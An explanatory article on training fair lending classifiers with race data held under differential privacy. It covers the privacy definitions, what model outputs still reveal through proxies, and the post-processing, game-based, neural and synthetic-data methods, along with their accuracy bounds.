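# Using Sensitive Attributes for Fair Classification under Differential Privacy, and What Predictions Still Reveal

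## What differential privacy promises about one person's attribute

A classifier is a program that sorts people into categories. A bank uses one to decide which applicants get a loan, and an employer may use one to decide whose application a recruiter reads. Researchers in fair classification try to prevent unequal treatment of groups defined by a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex. Differential privacy, which computer scientists introduced in 2006, is a mathematical standard for releasing statistics or models from personal data while limiting what the release reveals about any one person. It matters for fair classification because checking a classifier for racial bias requires some knowledge of people's race, which many people would rather not give to a company.

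In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act broadly prohibits racial discrimination in any part of a credit transaction, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, CFPB (2026), amended the regulation that implements the act. Since 21 July 2026, that regulation no longer mentions an "effects test", the doctrine that a neutral-looking policy can break the law through its unequal results. Greenberg Traurig finds it unclear whether courts will agree with this change, and KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws on unequal effects stay as they were. So a lender still has reason to check its outcomes by race, but it may have no race data. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019) described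 this problem in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, the paper that began the study of fair learning under differential privacy. US law kept race out of credit-scoring models and European law restricted even its collection, they wrote, but a lender can hardly guarantee fair treatment of a group whose members it cannot identify.

Suppose a third party, such as a regulator, holds the race data and helps test or train the lender's model. Differential privacy addresses whether the regulator can use the data without exposing any individual customer's race to the lender, but not what the lender can still guess about race from the model and the published statistics.

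### The definition

Take a table of data about a number of people, and an algorithm M that turns the table into an output, which may be a count, a chart or a trained model. M has to use some randomness, so that the same table can produce different outputs. Two tables are neighbours if they differ in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set O of possible outputs,

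Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

The probabilities come from M's randomness, not from anyone's uncertainty about the people in the table. The inequality must hold with D and D′ in either order, so when δ is zero (the "pure" version), one person's data can raise or lower the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. That factor is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and 2.72 at ε = 1. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data at all, so privacy is perfect but the output is useless. In *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-technical readers, Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018) suggested a rule of thumb that ε should be between about 1/1000 and 1, and noted that guidelines for choosing it did not yet exist. The US standards institute NIST has since published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

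Differential privacy is a condition on the algorithm, so inspecting a single output cannot show whether the condition holds. Nissim and colleagues give the example of a school employee who wants to publish a "representative" grade average of 3.5. If she got that number by looking up the alphabetically first pupil, she has published that pupil's grades, even though the number looks harmless.

The extra term δ needs care even when it is small. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, describe an algorithm that picks one of n people at random and prints that person's full record. Changing your record alters the output only if the algorithm picks you, which has probability 1/n, so the algorithm satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. With 1,000 customers, a δ of 0.001 would permit the regulator to publish somebody's race. Sensible values of δ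 are therefore far below 1/n. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, correct the common misreading that the pure guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ.

For the lender, the standard definition covers more than it needs to. The lender already knows its customers' postcodes, incomes and repayment histories, and hiding those from it would be pointless. Jagielski and colleagues therefore split the table in two: a part N with the non-sensitive features and the outcomes, and a column S with each person's sensitive attribute. An algorithm is differentially private in the sensitive attribute if, for every N, every pair of columns S and S′ that differ in one person's entry, and every set O of outputs,

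Pr[M(N, S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(N, S′) ∈ O] + δ.

Here only one person's race changes between the two worlds. Everything else about her stays fixed, and the definition treats it as known. Any calculation on N alone therefore needs no noise. But this attribute-level guarantee does not protect N. An algorithm that printed every customer's income would satisfy it, because changing a person's race would not change the printout.

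### Noise, repetition and later processing

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to compute the true answer and add random noise. The amount of noise depends on the query's sensitivity, which is the most the answer can change when one person's data changes. If the regulator counts the customers in group A, changing one person's group changes the count by 1, so the sensitivity is 1. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, whose density at x is (1/(2b))·e^(−|x|/b). This density has a sharp peak at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. The scale b is the sensitivity divided by ε.

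To see why this works, let the true count be c in one world and c + 1 in the neighbouring one. For any published number y, the distances |y − c| and |y − c − 1| differ by at most 1, so the densities at y differ by a factor of at most e^(1/b), which is e^ε when b = 1/ε.

At ε = 1, the noise added to a count has scale 1 and stays within 3 of zero 95% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the 95% bound is 30. The size of the noise does not depend on the number of customers, so an error of 3 is large for a count of 10 but negligible for a count of 250,000.

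Protecting one person's attribute is harder when statistics are released repeatedly. Nissim and colleagues describe two professors who publish statistics from the same student database a month apart. One reports that 202 of 3,005 first-year students come from families earning over $350,000, and the other reports 201 of 3,004. A classmate compares the figures, finds out who left in between, and concludes that his family earns over $350,000. If the university had answered both professors through a differentially private portal, they might have received 204 and 199, and she would have learned little from the difference.

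However, repeated releases about the same people weaken the guarantee, even when each one is noisy. By the basic composition theorem, if one release has parameter ε₁ and another has ε₂, the pair together is differentially private with parameter ε₁ + ε₂, and the δs also add. Some such weakening is unavoidable because averaging repeated answers cancels much of the noise. Suppose the regulator answers the same count query 100 times at ε = 1, with fresh noise each time. The average will nearly always lie within half a person of the truth, so rounding it recovers the exact count. The theorem gives a total of ε = 100 for these answers, which offers essentially no protection.

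For long sequences of small steps, adding up the privacy parameters gives too pessimistic a bound. Under the advanced composition theorem, in the form that Jagielski and colleagues use, T steps with parameter ε′ each have a total of 2ε′√(2T ln(1/δ)), if an additional δ is allowed and this total is below 1. Ten thousand steps at ε′ = 0.001 total 10 by simple addition, but about 0.96 by this formula with δ = 0.00001. Algorithms that train a model over many rounds rely on this smaller total.

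Processing an output after its release, by contrast, does not weaken the privacy guarantee. If someone applies a function f to the output of M, then f(M(D)) falls in a set R exactly when M(D) falls in the set of outputs that f maps into R. The definition already bounds the probability of every set of outputs, including this one, with the same ε and δ. If f is itself random, the argument holds for each outcome of its randomness and therefore on average. So the lender may round the regulator's noisy counts, feed them into an optimiser or combine them with maps and surname lists, and the result will depend on any one customer's recorded race no more than the noisy counts did. This holds only if nobody goes back to the race column, because a second look at the data is a new release, with its own ε to add.

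All this assumes that the regulator can be trusted with the raw answers. Local differential privacy avoids this assumption because people randomise their answers before anyone receives them.

### Two measures of fairness

To see what the regulator would compute, suppose the lender has 1,000 customers, 300 in group A and 700 in group B, and its classifier has approved some and refused others. Suppose also, unrealistically, that everyone knows which of the refused customers would have repaid.

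| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (300) | 160 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Group B (700) | 448 | 112 | 28 | 112 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, here approvals. Group A's rate is 180 out of 300, or 60%, and group B's is 476 out of 700, or 68%, so the gap is 8 percentage points.

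Equalized odds requires a classifier to make errors at the same rates in each group. Of the people who would repay, the classifier approves 160 of 200 in group A and 448 of 560 in group B, so the true positive rate is 80% in both. Of the people who would default, it approves 20 of 100 in A and 28 of 140 in B, so the false positive rate is 20% in both. The classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly but still has a gap in demographic parity, because a larger share of group B would repay. Closing that gap would violate equalized odds. If the lender approved 24 more members of A, all of whom would repay, both groups' approval rates would be 68%, but A's true positive rate would rise to 92% while B's stayed at 80%. In practice, people don't ask for exact equality. Jagielski and colleagues call a classifier γ-fair if the groups' true positive rates differ by at most γ and so do their false positive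 rates.

Both measures are calculated from the table, which requires knowing everyone's group. Changing one customer's group moves her to the cell directly above or below, so two of the eight counts change by 1 and the sensitivity of the whole table is 2. At ε = 1, each count then gets Laplace noise of scale 2, which stays within 6 people 95% of the time. An error of that size is negligible for the count of 448 but matters for the 20 approved defaulters in group A. If the noise turned 20 into 26 and left the neighbouring 80 unchanged, the measured false positive rate would rise from 20% to about 25%. If group A were a tenth of the size, with 2 approvals among 10 defaulters, the noise would make the measurement useless. Private statistics are therefore least accurate for the smallest groups, whose treatment an auditor may most want to check.

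### One thousand customers in two postcodes

Suppose the same 1,000 customers live in two postcodes of 500 each. Of the 300 people in group A, 250 live in postcode 1 and 50 in postcode 2. The lender knows where everyone lives. The regulator knows everyone's group and publishes the number of group A members in each postcode, adding Laplace noise of scale 1 to each count. Together, the two noisy counts satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1, because the postcodes are fixed and each person's group affects only the count for her own postcode.

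Ruth lives in postcode 1. Before the release, a lender that knew only the overall share would put the chance that Ruth belongs to A at 30%. Afterwards, it sees a private count that almost certainly lies between 247 and 253 out of 500, and puts the chance at about 50%. For a resident of postcode 2, the lender's estimate falls to about 10%. The lender has learned from the private count how good a proxy postcode is for the attribute.

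None of this depends on Ruth's own answer. If she had declined to tell the regulator her group, the count would have covered 499 people instead of 500, and the lender would still have arrived at about 50%. More noise would not help her much either. At ε = 0.1, the published count is between 220 and 280 most of the time, which still shows that roughly half the postcode is in A. At ε = 0.01, the noise would hide the pattern, but it would also make the count useless for checking fairness. If each postcode had 500,000 residents instead of 500, the pattern would be clear even at ε = 0.01.

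What the guarantee does limit is the further effect of Ruth's own answer. By Bayes' rule, someone who sees an output multiplies the odds that Ruth is in A by the ratio of two probabilities: that of the output if she is in A, and that of the output if she is not. With everyone else's data held fixed, the definition keeps this ratio between e^−ε and e^ε. A starting probability p can therefore rise to at most

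p / (p + (1 − p)·e^−ε),

and the lower limit is the same expression with e^ε in place of e^−ε. From 50%, Ruth's probability can go up to 73% at ε = 1, and to 52.5% at ε = 0.1. For a resident of postcode 2, starting from 10%, the ceilings are 23% and 11%. Kazan and colleagues proved that, for an attacker trying to find out whether someone is in the data at all, bounds of this form are equivalent to pure differential privacy. They also worked out the largest possible shift in percentage points, (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1), which is 24.5 points at ε = 1 and 2.5 points at ε = 0.1, whatever the starting probability.

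The best-informed attacker can reach 73% often. Suppose an attacker knows the groups of all 499 other residents of postcode 1, and 249 of them are in A. The true count is then 250 if Ruth is in A and 249 if she is not. Any published figure of 250 or more multiplies the odds that she is in A by the full factor e, and if she is in A, such a figure comes up half the time. By guessing "in A" whenever the figure exceeds 249.5, this attacker is right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An ordinary lender knows far less. If it regards each of the other residents as an even bet, its uncertainty about their total has a standard deviation of about 11 people, which is too large for it to detect the difference of one that Ruth's answer makes.

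So ε = 1, which the primer's rule of thumb allows, does not give very strong protection against a well-informed attacker. At ε = 0.1 the protection is strong, and the lender's jump from 30% to 50% is many times larger than any increase Ruth's own answer could cause.

### When other people's records depend on hers

The formula assumes that other people's records do not depend on Ruth's, or that the attacker already knows them. Neither is true for a lender who doesn't know the postcode's make-up. To that lender, each neighbour's answer is evidence about the neighbourhood and so about Ruth. This is why the lender's estimate could rise from 30% to about 50%, although the formula allows a rise only to 32% at ε = 0.1. The calculation has to start from the 50% that the population pattern justifies, and e^ε then limits what her own record can add. Kazan and colleagues call independence between people's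 records a strong assumption, and mention data on a contagious disease as a case where it may be unreasonable.

The promise weakens further when relatives' attributes are linked. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, describe Ada and her son Byron, who are both considering joining a differentially private survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genetic status influences Byron's. If both take part, the output contains a "double dose" of information about Ada, once through her own record and once through his, and her status can affect the output twice as much as ε suggests. The problem is worse for race, since people who live together often share it. If a lender knows that the four members of a household are all customers and all of one race, their answers move the count together, by 4, and the limit on how much the lender's odds can change becomes a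 factor of e^(4ε). At ε = 1 that factor is about 55, enough to raise the lender's confidence in a guess about the household's race from 50% to 98%. At ε = 0.1 it raises that confidence to 60%. A regulator who wants to protect households therefore has to account for their size when setting ε.

Tschantz and colleagues argue that differential privacy limits a causal effect. If we change Ada's entry in the table and leave Byron's alone, the probability of any output changes by at most a factor of e^ε, however closely the two are related. A number of papers have said that differential privacy tacitly assumes independence, but on this account the assumption is needed only if we read the guarantee as a limit on what an observer can learn about Ada from all sources together. This account seems right, though it may give Ada less than she hoped for, because the guarantee covers the entry she supplied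 and not her genetic status, which Byron's entry also reflects.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith put the same idea in terms of beliefs. They compare what an observer concludes from the real output with what the observer would have concluded if the algorithm had run on a table with one person's record replaced by a default value. A small ε keeps the two conclusions close for any prior beliefs, including beliefs about who is related to whom. No useful release can meet the stronger guarantee that it will not change anyone's beliefs about a person. In their example, an insurer that reads a study of smoking and lung disease will raise the premium of Alice, a smoker, whether or not she took part.

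The US Census Bureau took this view of its own 2020 figures. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, a paper mostly by Bureau staff, imagine that the Bureau swaps the census record of Jessie, a 52-year-old Hispanic Asian woman, for that of a 60-year-old white man before computing anything. Her record could not then have caused anything the output suggests about her. On this view, an inference about Jessie from the make-up of her community is statistical and does not breach confidentiality, even if it is unwelcome to her. Other researchers contest this position.

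In the lender's case, Jagielski and colleagues acknowledged from the start that their guarantee "does *not* promise that the company will be unable to infer race". If postcodes matched race perfectly, for example, a differentially private computation might reveal the match, and the company could then infer its customers' race from their addresses.

Even when postcode almost determines the attribute, the guarantee protects the exceptions. Suppose 499 of the 500 residents of postcode 1 belong to group A, and Ruth is the one who does not. A lender that knows this pattern puts the odds that she is in A at 499 to 1. At ε = 1, her own answer can lower those odds only to about 184 to 1, so the lender still wrongly believes, with more than 99% confidence, that she belongs to A.

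## Training a fair lending model on race data held by a regulator

Researchers first approached the lender's problem through trusted intermediaries and cryptography. In 2017, Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed that a trusted third party could hold people's sensitive attributes and help companies build fair models. In *Blind Justice* (2018), Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues raised two problems with this. Customers would have to disclose their race to the third party, whose files could be stolen, and the company would have to reveal its model, which it may consider a trade secret. They designed a cryptographic system that hides each customer's race from everyone else and lets only the lender see the model.

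The system uses secure multi-party computation, which lets two parties calculate something from their combined secrets and learn only the answer. Each customer codes her race as a number z and picks a random number r between 0 and 2^64 − 1. She sends r to the regulator and z − r to the lender, with the subtraction wrapping around at 2^64. Either share alone is a random number, but together they determine z. The lender and the regulator then train the model on the shares, which reveals only the finished model, and only to the lender. The regulator keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of the certified model. If a customer later challenges a refusal, the regulator can check whether the certified model would also have refused her. The system assumes that both parties follow the protocol and never pool their shares.

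Jagielski and colleagues argue that secure computation provides the wrong guarantee, because it hides the inputs but doesn't limit what the output reveals about them. Their example is the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by a boundary. In its standard form, the model is stored as a list of the training records that fix the boundary's position. If race is one of the features, a lender that receives the model can read the race of every customer on the list, even if race is unrelated to everything else in the data.

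A lender can learn someone's race from the fair model even if race is left out of the features, as it normally would be. Suppose training involves no randomness, and the lender knows everyone's group except Ruth's. It can train the model once with Ruth in group A and once with her in group B, and see which version matches the model the protocol produced. If the two versions differ, the lender has learned Ruth's group without breaking any encryption. Differential privacy prevents this because any given model is then nearly as likely with Ruth in group A as in group B.

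Kilbertus and colleagues describe a variant that also keeps the customers' other data encrypted and takes about twice as much computation. The lender then can't combine the model with what it knows about each customer, but this helps little when the lender already has its customers' files.

Secure computation and differential privacy solve different problems, so a regulator can use both. Jagielski and colleagues assume for simplicity that the regulator holds the race column and the lender holds the rest, but they note that the regulator and lender could run a differentially private algorithm inside a secure computation. LinkedIn later built a similar two-party protocol to measure bias.

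### Adjusting the decisions after training

The simpler of Jagielski and colleagues' two algorithms corrects an existing classifier. It adapts a method that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro published in 2016.

The lender first trains an ordinary classifier on its customers' features and repayment records. This step doesn't use race, so it needs no noise. The regulator then sorts the m customers into cells by prediction, group and actual outcome. With two groups there are eight cells, as in the earlier table of 1,000 customers. The regulator computes the fraction of customers in each cell and adds Laplace noise of scale 2/(mε) to each fraction, because dividing the counts by m changes the table's sensitivity from 2 to 2/m.

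The regulator then uses the noisy fractions to choose four approval probabilities, one for each combination of group (A or B) and classifier decision (approve or refuse). The error rate and each group's true and false positive rates are linear in these probabilities, so a linear program can find the values that minimize error while keeping the gaps between groups within the permitted limit. Because this step uses no race data beyond the noisy fractions, the whole procedure is differentially private in race with parameter ε and δ = 0.

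Suppose that, for the same 1,000 customers, the classifier is better at recognising good borrowers in group B. It approves 80% of the people in A who would repay, 90% of those in B who would repay, and 20% of the people in each group who would default. Ignoring the noise, the best adjustment for reaching equalized odds keeps A's decisions as they are, refuses about 11% of the members of B whom the classifier approves, chosen at random, and approves about 3% of those it refuses. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. Nobody in A is better off, 56 fewer good borrowers in B get loans, and the overall error rate rises from 14.4% to 20%. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that, even without privacy, the method does not in general come close to the best fair classifier.

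The decisions in this example can also reveal an applicant's race. Group A's decisions never change, so if the lender sees that an applicant passed the classifier but was refused, it knows that she belongs to group B. The privacy guarantee covers the race entries in the training table, but not the race that someone must supply for each new decision. Using race in this way may also be illegal, since two applicants with identical files can have different chances of a loan because of their race. If only the regulator holds race data, every loan decision would require another secure computation, which Jagielski and colleagues think is probably not feasible.

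They also prove how much the noise can cost. With probability at least 1 − β, each gap exceeds the permitted γ by at most

8 ln(4k/β) / (q·m·ε − 4 ln(4k/β)),

where k is the number of groups and q is the share of customers in the smallest combination of group and actual outcome. In the example that combination is the 100 members of A who would default, so q is 10%. For two groups and 95% confidence, ln(4k/β) is ln 160, or about 5.08, and at ε = 1 the bound becomes 40.6/(0.1m − 20.3). A similar bound, 24k ln(4k/β)/(mε), limits how far the error rate can rise above that of the same method without noise.

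| Customers | Most the gap can exceed γ | Most the error rate can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The guarantee is useful with 10,000 customers but weak with 2,000, when even at γ = 0 it would allow a false positive rate of 20% in one group and 43% in the other. The number of customers and ε enter the formulas only as a product, so a regulator that wants ε = 0.1 needs ten times as many customers for the same bound. The bounds also apply only to the customers in the training data, and sampling error can make the gap larger among future applicants.

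These are worst cases, and noise of a few people rarely moves a rate measured on 200 people by more than two or three percentage points. But about half of the bound comes from an allowance that the algorithm adds however small the noise turns out to be. It loosens the limit on each gap because the noise might otherwise make the true best solution look unfair and rule it out. In the example, with 2,000 customers in the same proportions, the allowance adds about 5 points to the permitted gap between true positive rates. The linear program will use this allowance, because turning away good borrowers in B raises the error rate, so it will close only about half of the original 10-point gap. With 10,000 customers, the allowance shrinks to about 1 point. It cannot reach zero, because exact fairness and pure differential privacy together rule out useful accuracy.

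### A game between a learner and an auditor

The other algorithm in Jagielski and colleagues makes the classifier fair during training, so that the finished product does not need race as an input. It adapts a 2018 method by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues that treats training as a game between two players, the Learner and the Auditor. Both are parts of the same program. The Learner proposes classifiers from some fixed class, such as all linear scoring rules, and the Auditor sets penalties for unfairness. The Learner tries to minimise, and the Auditor to maximise, the quantity

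error rate + λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + λ₃v₃ + λ₄v₄.

With two groups, a model can break the fairness limit in four ways, because its true positive rate or its false positive rate can be too high in group A or in group B. Each v is the amount by which a gap in one direction exceeds γ, and each λ is the penalty per unit of that excess. The λs can add up to at most the bound B.

In every round, the Auditor sets the penalties from a running total of past violations, with the heaviest penalty on the worst violation. The Learner converts these penalties into a training loss for approving each customer. If recent classifiers have turned away too many good borrowers in group A, for example, the loss falls for approving a member of A who would repay and rises for approving a similar member of B. The Learner then looks for the classifier with the lowest total loss.

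Always choosing the classifier with the lowest loss could expose someone's race, so the Learner uses the exponential mechanism. This picks a classifier at random with probability proportional to exp(−ε′ × loss/(2 × sensitivity)), where ε′ is the privacy parameter for one round. Classifiers with lower loss are more likely to be picked, but no single customer's race can change the odds much. The Auditor measures the chosen classifier's violations, adds Laplace noise and updates its totals. After T rounds, the algorithm outputs all T classifiers, and the lender draws one at random for each decision.

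Race enters this procedure only through the costs and the measured violations. The classifiers use ordinary features, so the lender doesn't need to know anyone's race when it makes a decision. But the classifiers can then improve the treatment of group A only through features that correlate with membership of A, such as postcode. A lender that compares the fair model with an ordinary one may therefore learn which features are good proxies for race, since differential privacy doesn't hide population patterns of this kind.

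The cap B limits the penalty for unfairness. If B is small, the Learner may do better by accepting the penalty than by being fair. Suppose play ends in a state where neither player could gain more than ν by switching strategy. The error rate is then at most 2ν above that of the best γ-fair classifier, and each gap exceeds γ by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. Even if ν were zero, B would have to be at least 20 to keep this bound on the excess gap to 5 percentage points or less.

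Without privacy, a large B only adds computing time, since more rounds bring ν arbitrarily close to zero. With privacy, all the rounds share a fixed total ε. By the advanced composition theorem, the noise in each round grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so further rounds eventually stop helping. The best achievable ν then grows in proportion to B. If we write it as cB, the excess gap is at most 1/B + 2c and the excess error is at most 2cB. For example, if c is 0.001, the bounds at B = 20 are about 5 points for the gap and 4 points for the error. At B = 100, they are about 1 point for the gap and 20 points for the error. The regulator therefore faces a tradeoff between accuracy and fairness that would not arise without the privacy requirement.

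The number c shrinks in proportion to 1/√(mε), so halving it takes about four times as many customers. The post-processing algorithm needs only twice as many to halve its excess error.

### The price of leaving race out of decisions

If the classifiers may use race, much of this difficulty goes away. Jagielski and colleagues consider the weaker goal of equalizing only false positive rates. They add crude rules to the class of classifiers that decide on group membership alone, such as "approve everyone in A and nobody else". Mixing in a little of such a rule can repair any gap with little loss of accuracy, so modest penalties are enough to enforce fairness. For two groups, B can be as low as 2, with an excess gap of at most 2ν, and the trade-off involving B disappears.

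They also give evidence that the advantage is not just an artifact of their proof. They look at the lowest error rate that any classifier in the class can achieve while keeping the gap in false positive rates within γ. The sensitivity of this minimum error rate is of order 1/m when race is an input, but can be at least of order 1/(γm) when it isn't. For γ = 0.02, the second is about 50 times the first, up to constants.

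A small artificial data set shows why. Take 1,000 customers, 500 in each group. In group A, everyone would default, and 10 people have a savings account. In group B, 250 people would repay, and all of them have accounts. The other 250 would default, and 10 of them have accounts. The lender has only two rules, "refuse everyone" and "approve everyone with a savings account", but it may choose between them at random. The account rule wrongly approves 20 people, so its error rate is 2%. Its false positive rate is 2% in A and 4% in B, a difference that just satisfies γ = 0.02.

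If the recorded group of one person, a defaulter with an account, is changed from A to B, the false positive rates become 1.8% in A and 4.4% in B, and the account rule breaks the limit. The lender can then meet the limit only by refusing everyone about 22% of the time, which raises the error rate from 2% to 7.2%. If the lender could also use the rule "approve everyone in A", applying it about 0.6% of the time would bring the gap back to 2 points, with an error rate of 2.4%.

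The proof by Jagielski and colleagues uses a similar data set, but changes one customer's ordinary feature instead of her group. The variation here shows that changing only her group can have just as large an effect. To publish the lowest achievable error with differential privacy, an analyst would have to add enough noise to hide a jump of 5 points in one case and a fraction of a point in the other. This result is about estimating one number, and does not prove that every private learner that ignores race must perform badly.

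Their 2019 experiment supported this. They used the Communities and Crime data, about 2,000 records that each describe a US community and its police force, to predict which communities had high rates of violent crime. The post-processing algorithm achieved good combinations of accuracy and fairness at meaningful values of ε. The game-based algorithm did not, and they could draw its trade-off curve only at values of ε they called unreasonable. They calculated that ten times as much data would give the same curve at a reasonable ε. They concluded that a ban on using race at decision time may be "extremely burdensome" for anyone who also wants differential privacy and has little data.

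The algorithm that works on a small lender's data requires every applicant's race and may be unlawful, but the lender has too few customers to use the one that avoids both problems.

### Neural networks and small batches

Later researchers kept race out of the decisions and looked for better training methods. *Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning* (Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck, 2020) extended the approach to neural networks. Its method limits the difference between each group's average and the whole population's. It averages predictions for demographic parity, predictions among people with the same actual outcome for equalized odds, and errors for a third criterion, accuracy parity.

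Training minimises the ordinary loss plus penalties on these differences, and it raises the penalties after each pass through the data if the differences persist. This resembles the game between Learner and Auditor, but the method adds noise at a different point. The ordinary loss and the population averages do not involve race, so the method leaves them exact. The group averages do depend on race, so it limits how much any one person can contribute to them (clipping) and adds Gaussian noise. Like the game-based algorithm, it protects only the sensitive attribute.

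The noise depends heavily on the size of the smallest group. Neural networks train on small random batches, and if C is the clipping limit and λ the largest allowed penalty, the sensitivity of one training step is at most 2Cλ/(n − 1), where n is the number of people in the batch from the smallest group. In a batch of 256 people, a group that makes up 8% of the data has about 20 members. In a batch of 64 it has about 5, and the sensitivity is nearly five times as large. Setting C too low discards much of the information about unfairness, while setting it too high adds so much noise that the information is obscured. Values between 10 and 20 worked best in the paper's tests.

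The extended version of the paper also deals with people who decline to state their attribute. If only a fraction r of customers state it, the groups shrink and the sensitivity grows by a factor of 1/r, so the noise doubles if half of them refuse.

Tran and colleagues reported their main results for a bank's marketing data with 11,162 records and two age groups, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Their private and fair network was about as accurate as an ordinary one, at roughly 80%. Its fairness gaps were comparable to those of fair methods without privacy, and considerably smaller than those of a rival private method that randomises people's attributes before training. Accuracy fell slightly as they relaxed the privacy guarantee, because the fairness penalties work more precisely with less noise, and greater fairness reduces accuracy somewhat.

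Lowy, Razaviyayn and Gupta (2022), in *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning*, pointed out that no earlier method came with a proof that training on small batches would converge, and they provided one for theirs. Their method penalises a single measure of dependence between predictions and the sensitive attribute, the exponential Rényi mutual information. To calculate it, one squares the share of the data in each combination of prediction and group, divides that by the product of the prediction's overall share and the group's overall share, adds up the results for all combinations, and subtracts 1 from the total.

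The measure is zero exactly when predictions are independent of the attribute, a condition called demographic parity. It is about 0.006 for the earlier table, where the classifier approves 60% of group A and 68% of group B. It would be 1 if the classifier approved everyone in B and nobody in A. A version calculated separately for each actual outcome measures equalized odds. A low value also guarantees small gaps on several other common measures of unfairness.

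This measure depends on frequencies in the whole data set, so a small batch gives a biased estimate of how to reduce it. Lowy and colleagues rewrite it as the maximum, over a small table of auxiliary numbers, of an average with one term per person. A random batch then gives an unbiased estimate of the direction for each training step. Training alternates between adjusting the model to lower the total and adjusting the auxiliary numbers to raise it, adding Gaussian noise in both steps. The user can choose to protect only the sensitive attribute or, with more noise, every feature.

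Lowy and colleagues also restrict their theorem to data sets in which every group makes up at least some fraction ρ, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to 1/ρ. The earlier papers treat this condition loosely. The game-based algorithm and the method of Tran and colleagues both set their noise according to the actual size of the smallest group. That size comes from the race column, so strictly speaking it has to be public, or bounded in advance, for the privacy guarantee to hold.

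They trained logistic regression models on four standard tabular datasets, covering incomes, credit-card defaults and Parkinson's disease, with ε from 0.5 to 9. Compared with the method of Tran and colleagues at equal accuracy, they reported an average improvement of about 80% in the demographic parity gap (median 66%) and 97% for equalized odds (median 90%). Their method also beat the algorithms of Jagielski and colleagues on equalized odds at every privacy level. So by 2022, a private and fair classifier that did not need race at decision time was more practical than the 2019 experiment had suggested, at least for simple models.

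Lowy and colleagues also trained a larger model, an image network with about 1.6 million parameters, to sort photographs of faces into nine age groups, with race, in five categories, as the sensitive attribute. Earlier methods mostly ended up giving the same answer for every face. Theirs trained stably, but only with ε between 10 and 100. At ε = 10, a person's own entry can shift an observer's odds by a factor of up to about 22,000, which is almost no formal protection. They defended these values by noting that Jagielski and colleagues had used values above 100 in smaller experiments.

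### Synthetic data with a weaker link to the attribute

All these methods produce a classifier for one task. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues, 2025) instead presents FLIP, a system for releasing artificial records that imitate a real table, so that others can train whatever models they like. FLIP tries to make everything else in the artificial table independent of the sensitive attribute, which is sex in the experiments. It protects whole records, including people's incomes and occupations, not only the sensitive attribute.

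Its measure of dependence comes from the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. Suppose we score how similar each pair of people is in one set of characteristics, and then score the same pairs on another set. The criterion is high if pairs that are alike in one respect tend to be alike in the other. If K and L are the two tables of scores for n people, and H is a matrix that subtracts averages, it equals

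tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)²,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A normalised version, centred kernel alignment, adjusts for the scale of the scores.

FLIP applies the normalised version somewhat indirectly. Its neural network compresses each record into a set of internal values and then reconstructs the record from them. Once the network reproduces the data well, Hyrup and colleagues train it further so that the internal values follow similar patterns for men and women, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original network. This makes the two groups harder to tell apart, but it does not guarantee that the internal values are fully independent of sex, despite the paper's title.

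FLIP's approach to fairness also complicates its privacy accounting. To give men and women equal weight, it draws equal numbers of each into every training batch, so it selects each member of the smaller group more often. In the bound the paper uses, privacy loss grows with the square of the selection rate. A group selected twice as often therefore needs twice as much noise for the same protection.

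Hyrup and colleagues tested FLIP on four census tables of 16,000 to 44,000 people each. They measured how often a classifier wrongly guessed someone's sex from the other columns, averaging the error rates for men and women so that 50% is chance. At ε = 3, this error was 68% higher in relative terms in the artificial data than in the real data. With PreFair and TabularARGN, two earlier systems for fair and private synthetic data, it was 26% and 13% higher at the same ε. But FLIP also reduced a standard measure of how well models trained on the artificial data predict the usual target, such as income, by about 10%, compared with 16% for PreFair and 6% for TabularARGN.

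The guessing error rose by 67% without differential privacy and by almost the same amount with it. On a stricter test, which checks whether the records still fall into clusters that match the guessed sex, the improvement was smaller with differential privacy (21%) than without it (27%).

FLIP goes further than the other methods because it weakens the proxies in the released table, while differential privacy alone would preserve them. But it can't change the proxies in the real world, so a company that has a customer's real file and learns from another source how occupation or marital status correlates with sex can guess that customer's sex as well as before. Weakening the proxies also distorts the data. Hyrup and colleagues warn that FLIP can produce impossible records, such as male wives. Because the artificial table understates the real differences between men and women, a regulator could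 not use it to measure them.

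## The proof that exact fairness and strict privacy rule out useful accuracy

The regulator's post-processing method always had to allow some extra unfairness, and a theorem in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) explains why. Differential privacy sometimes makes it impossible for an algorithm to produce a classifier with exactly equal error rates across groups, even when the algorithm has access to the whole population and so has no sampling error.

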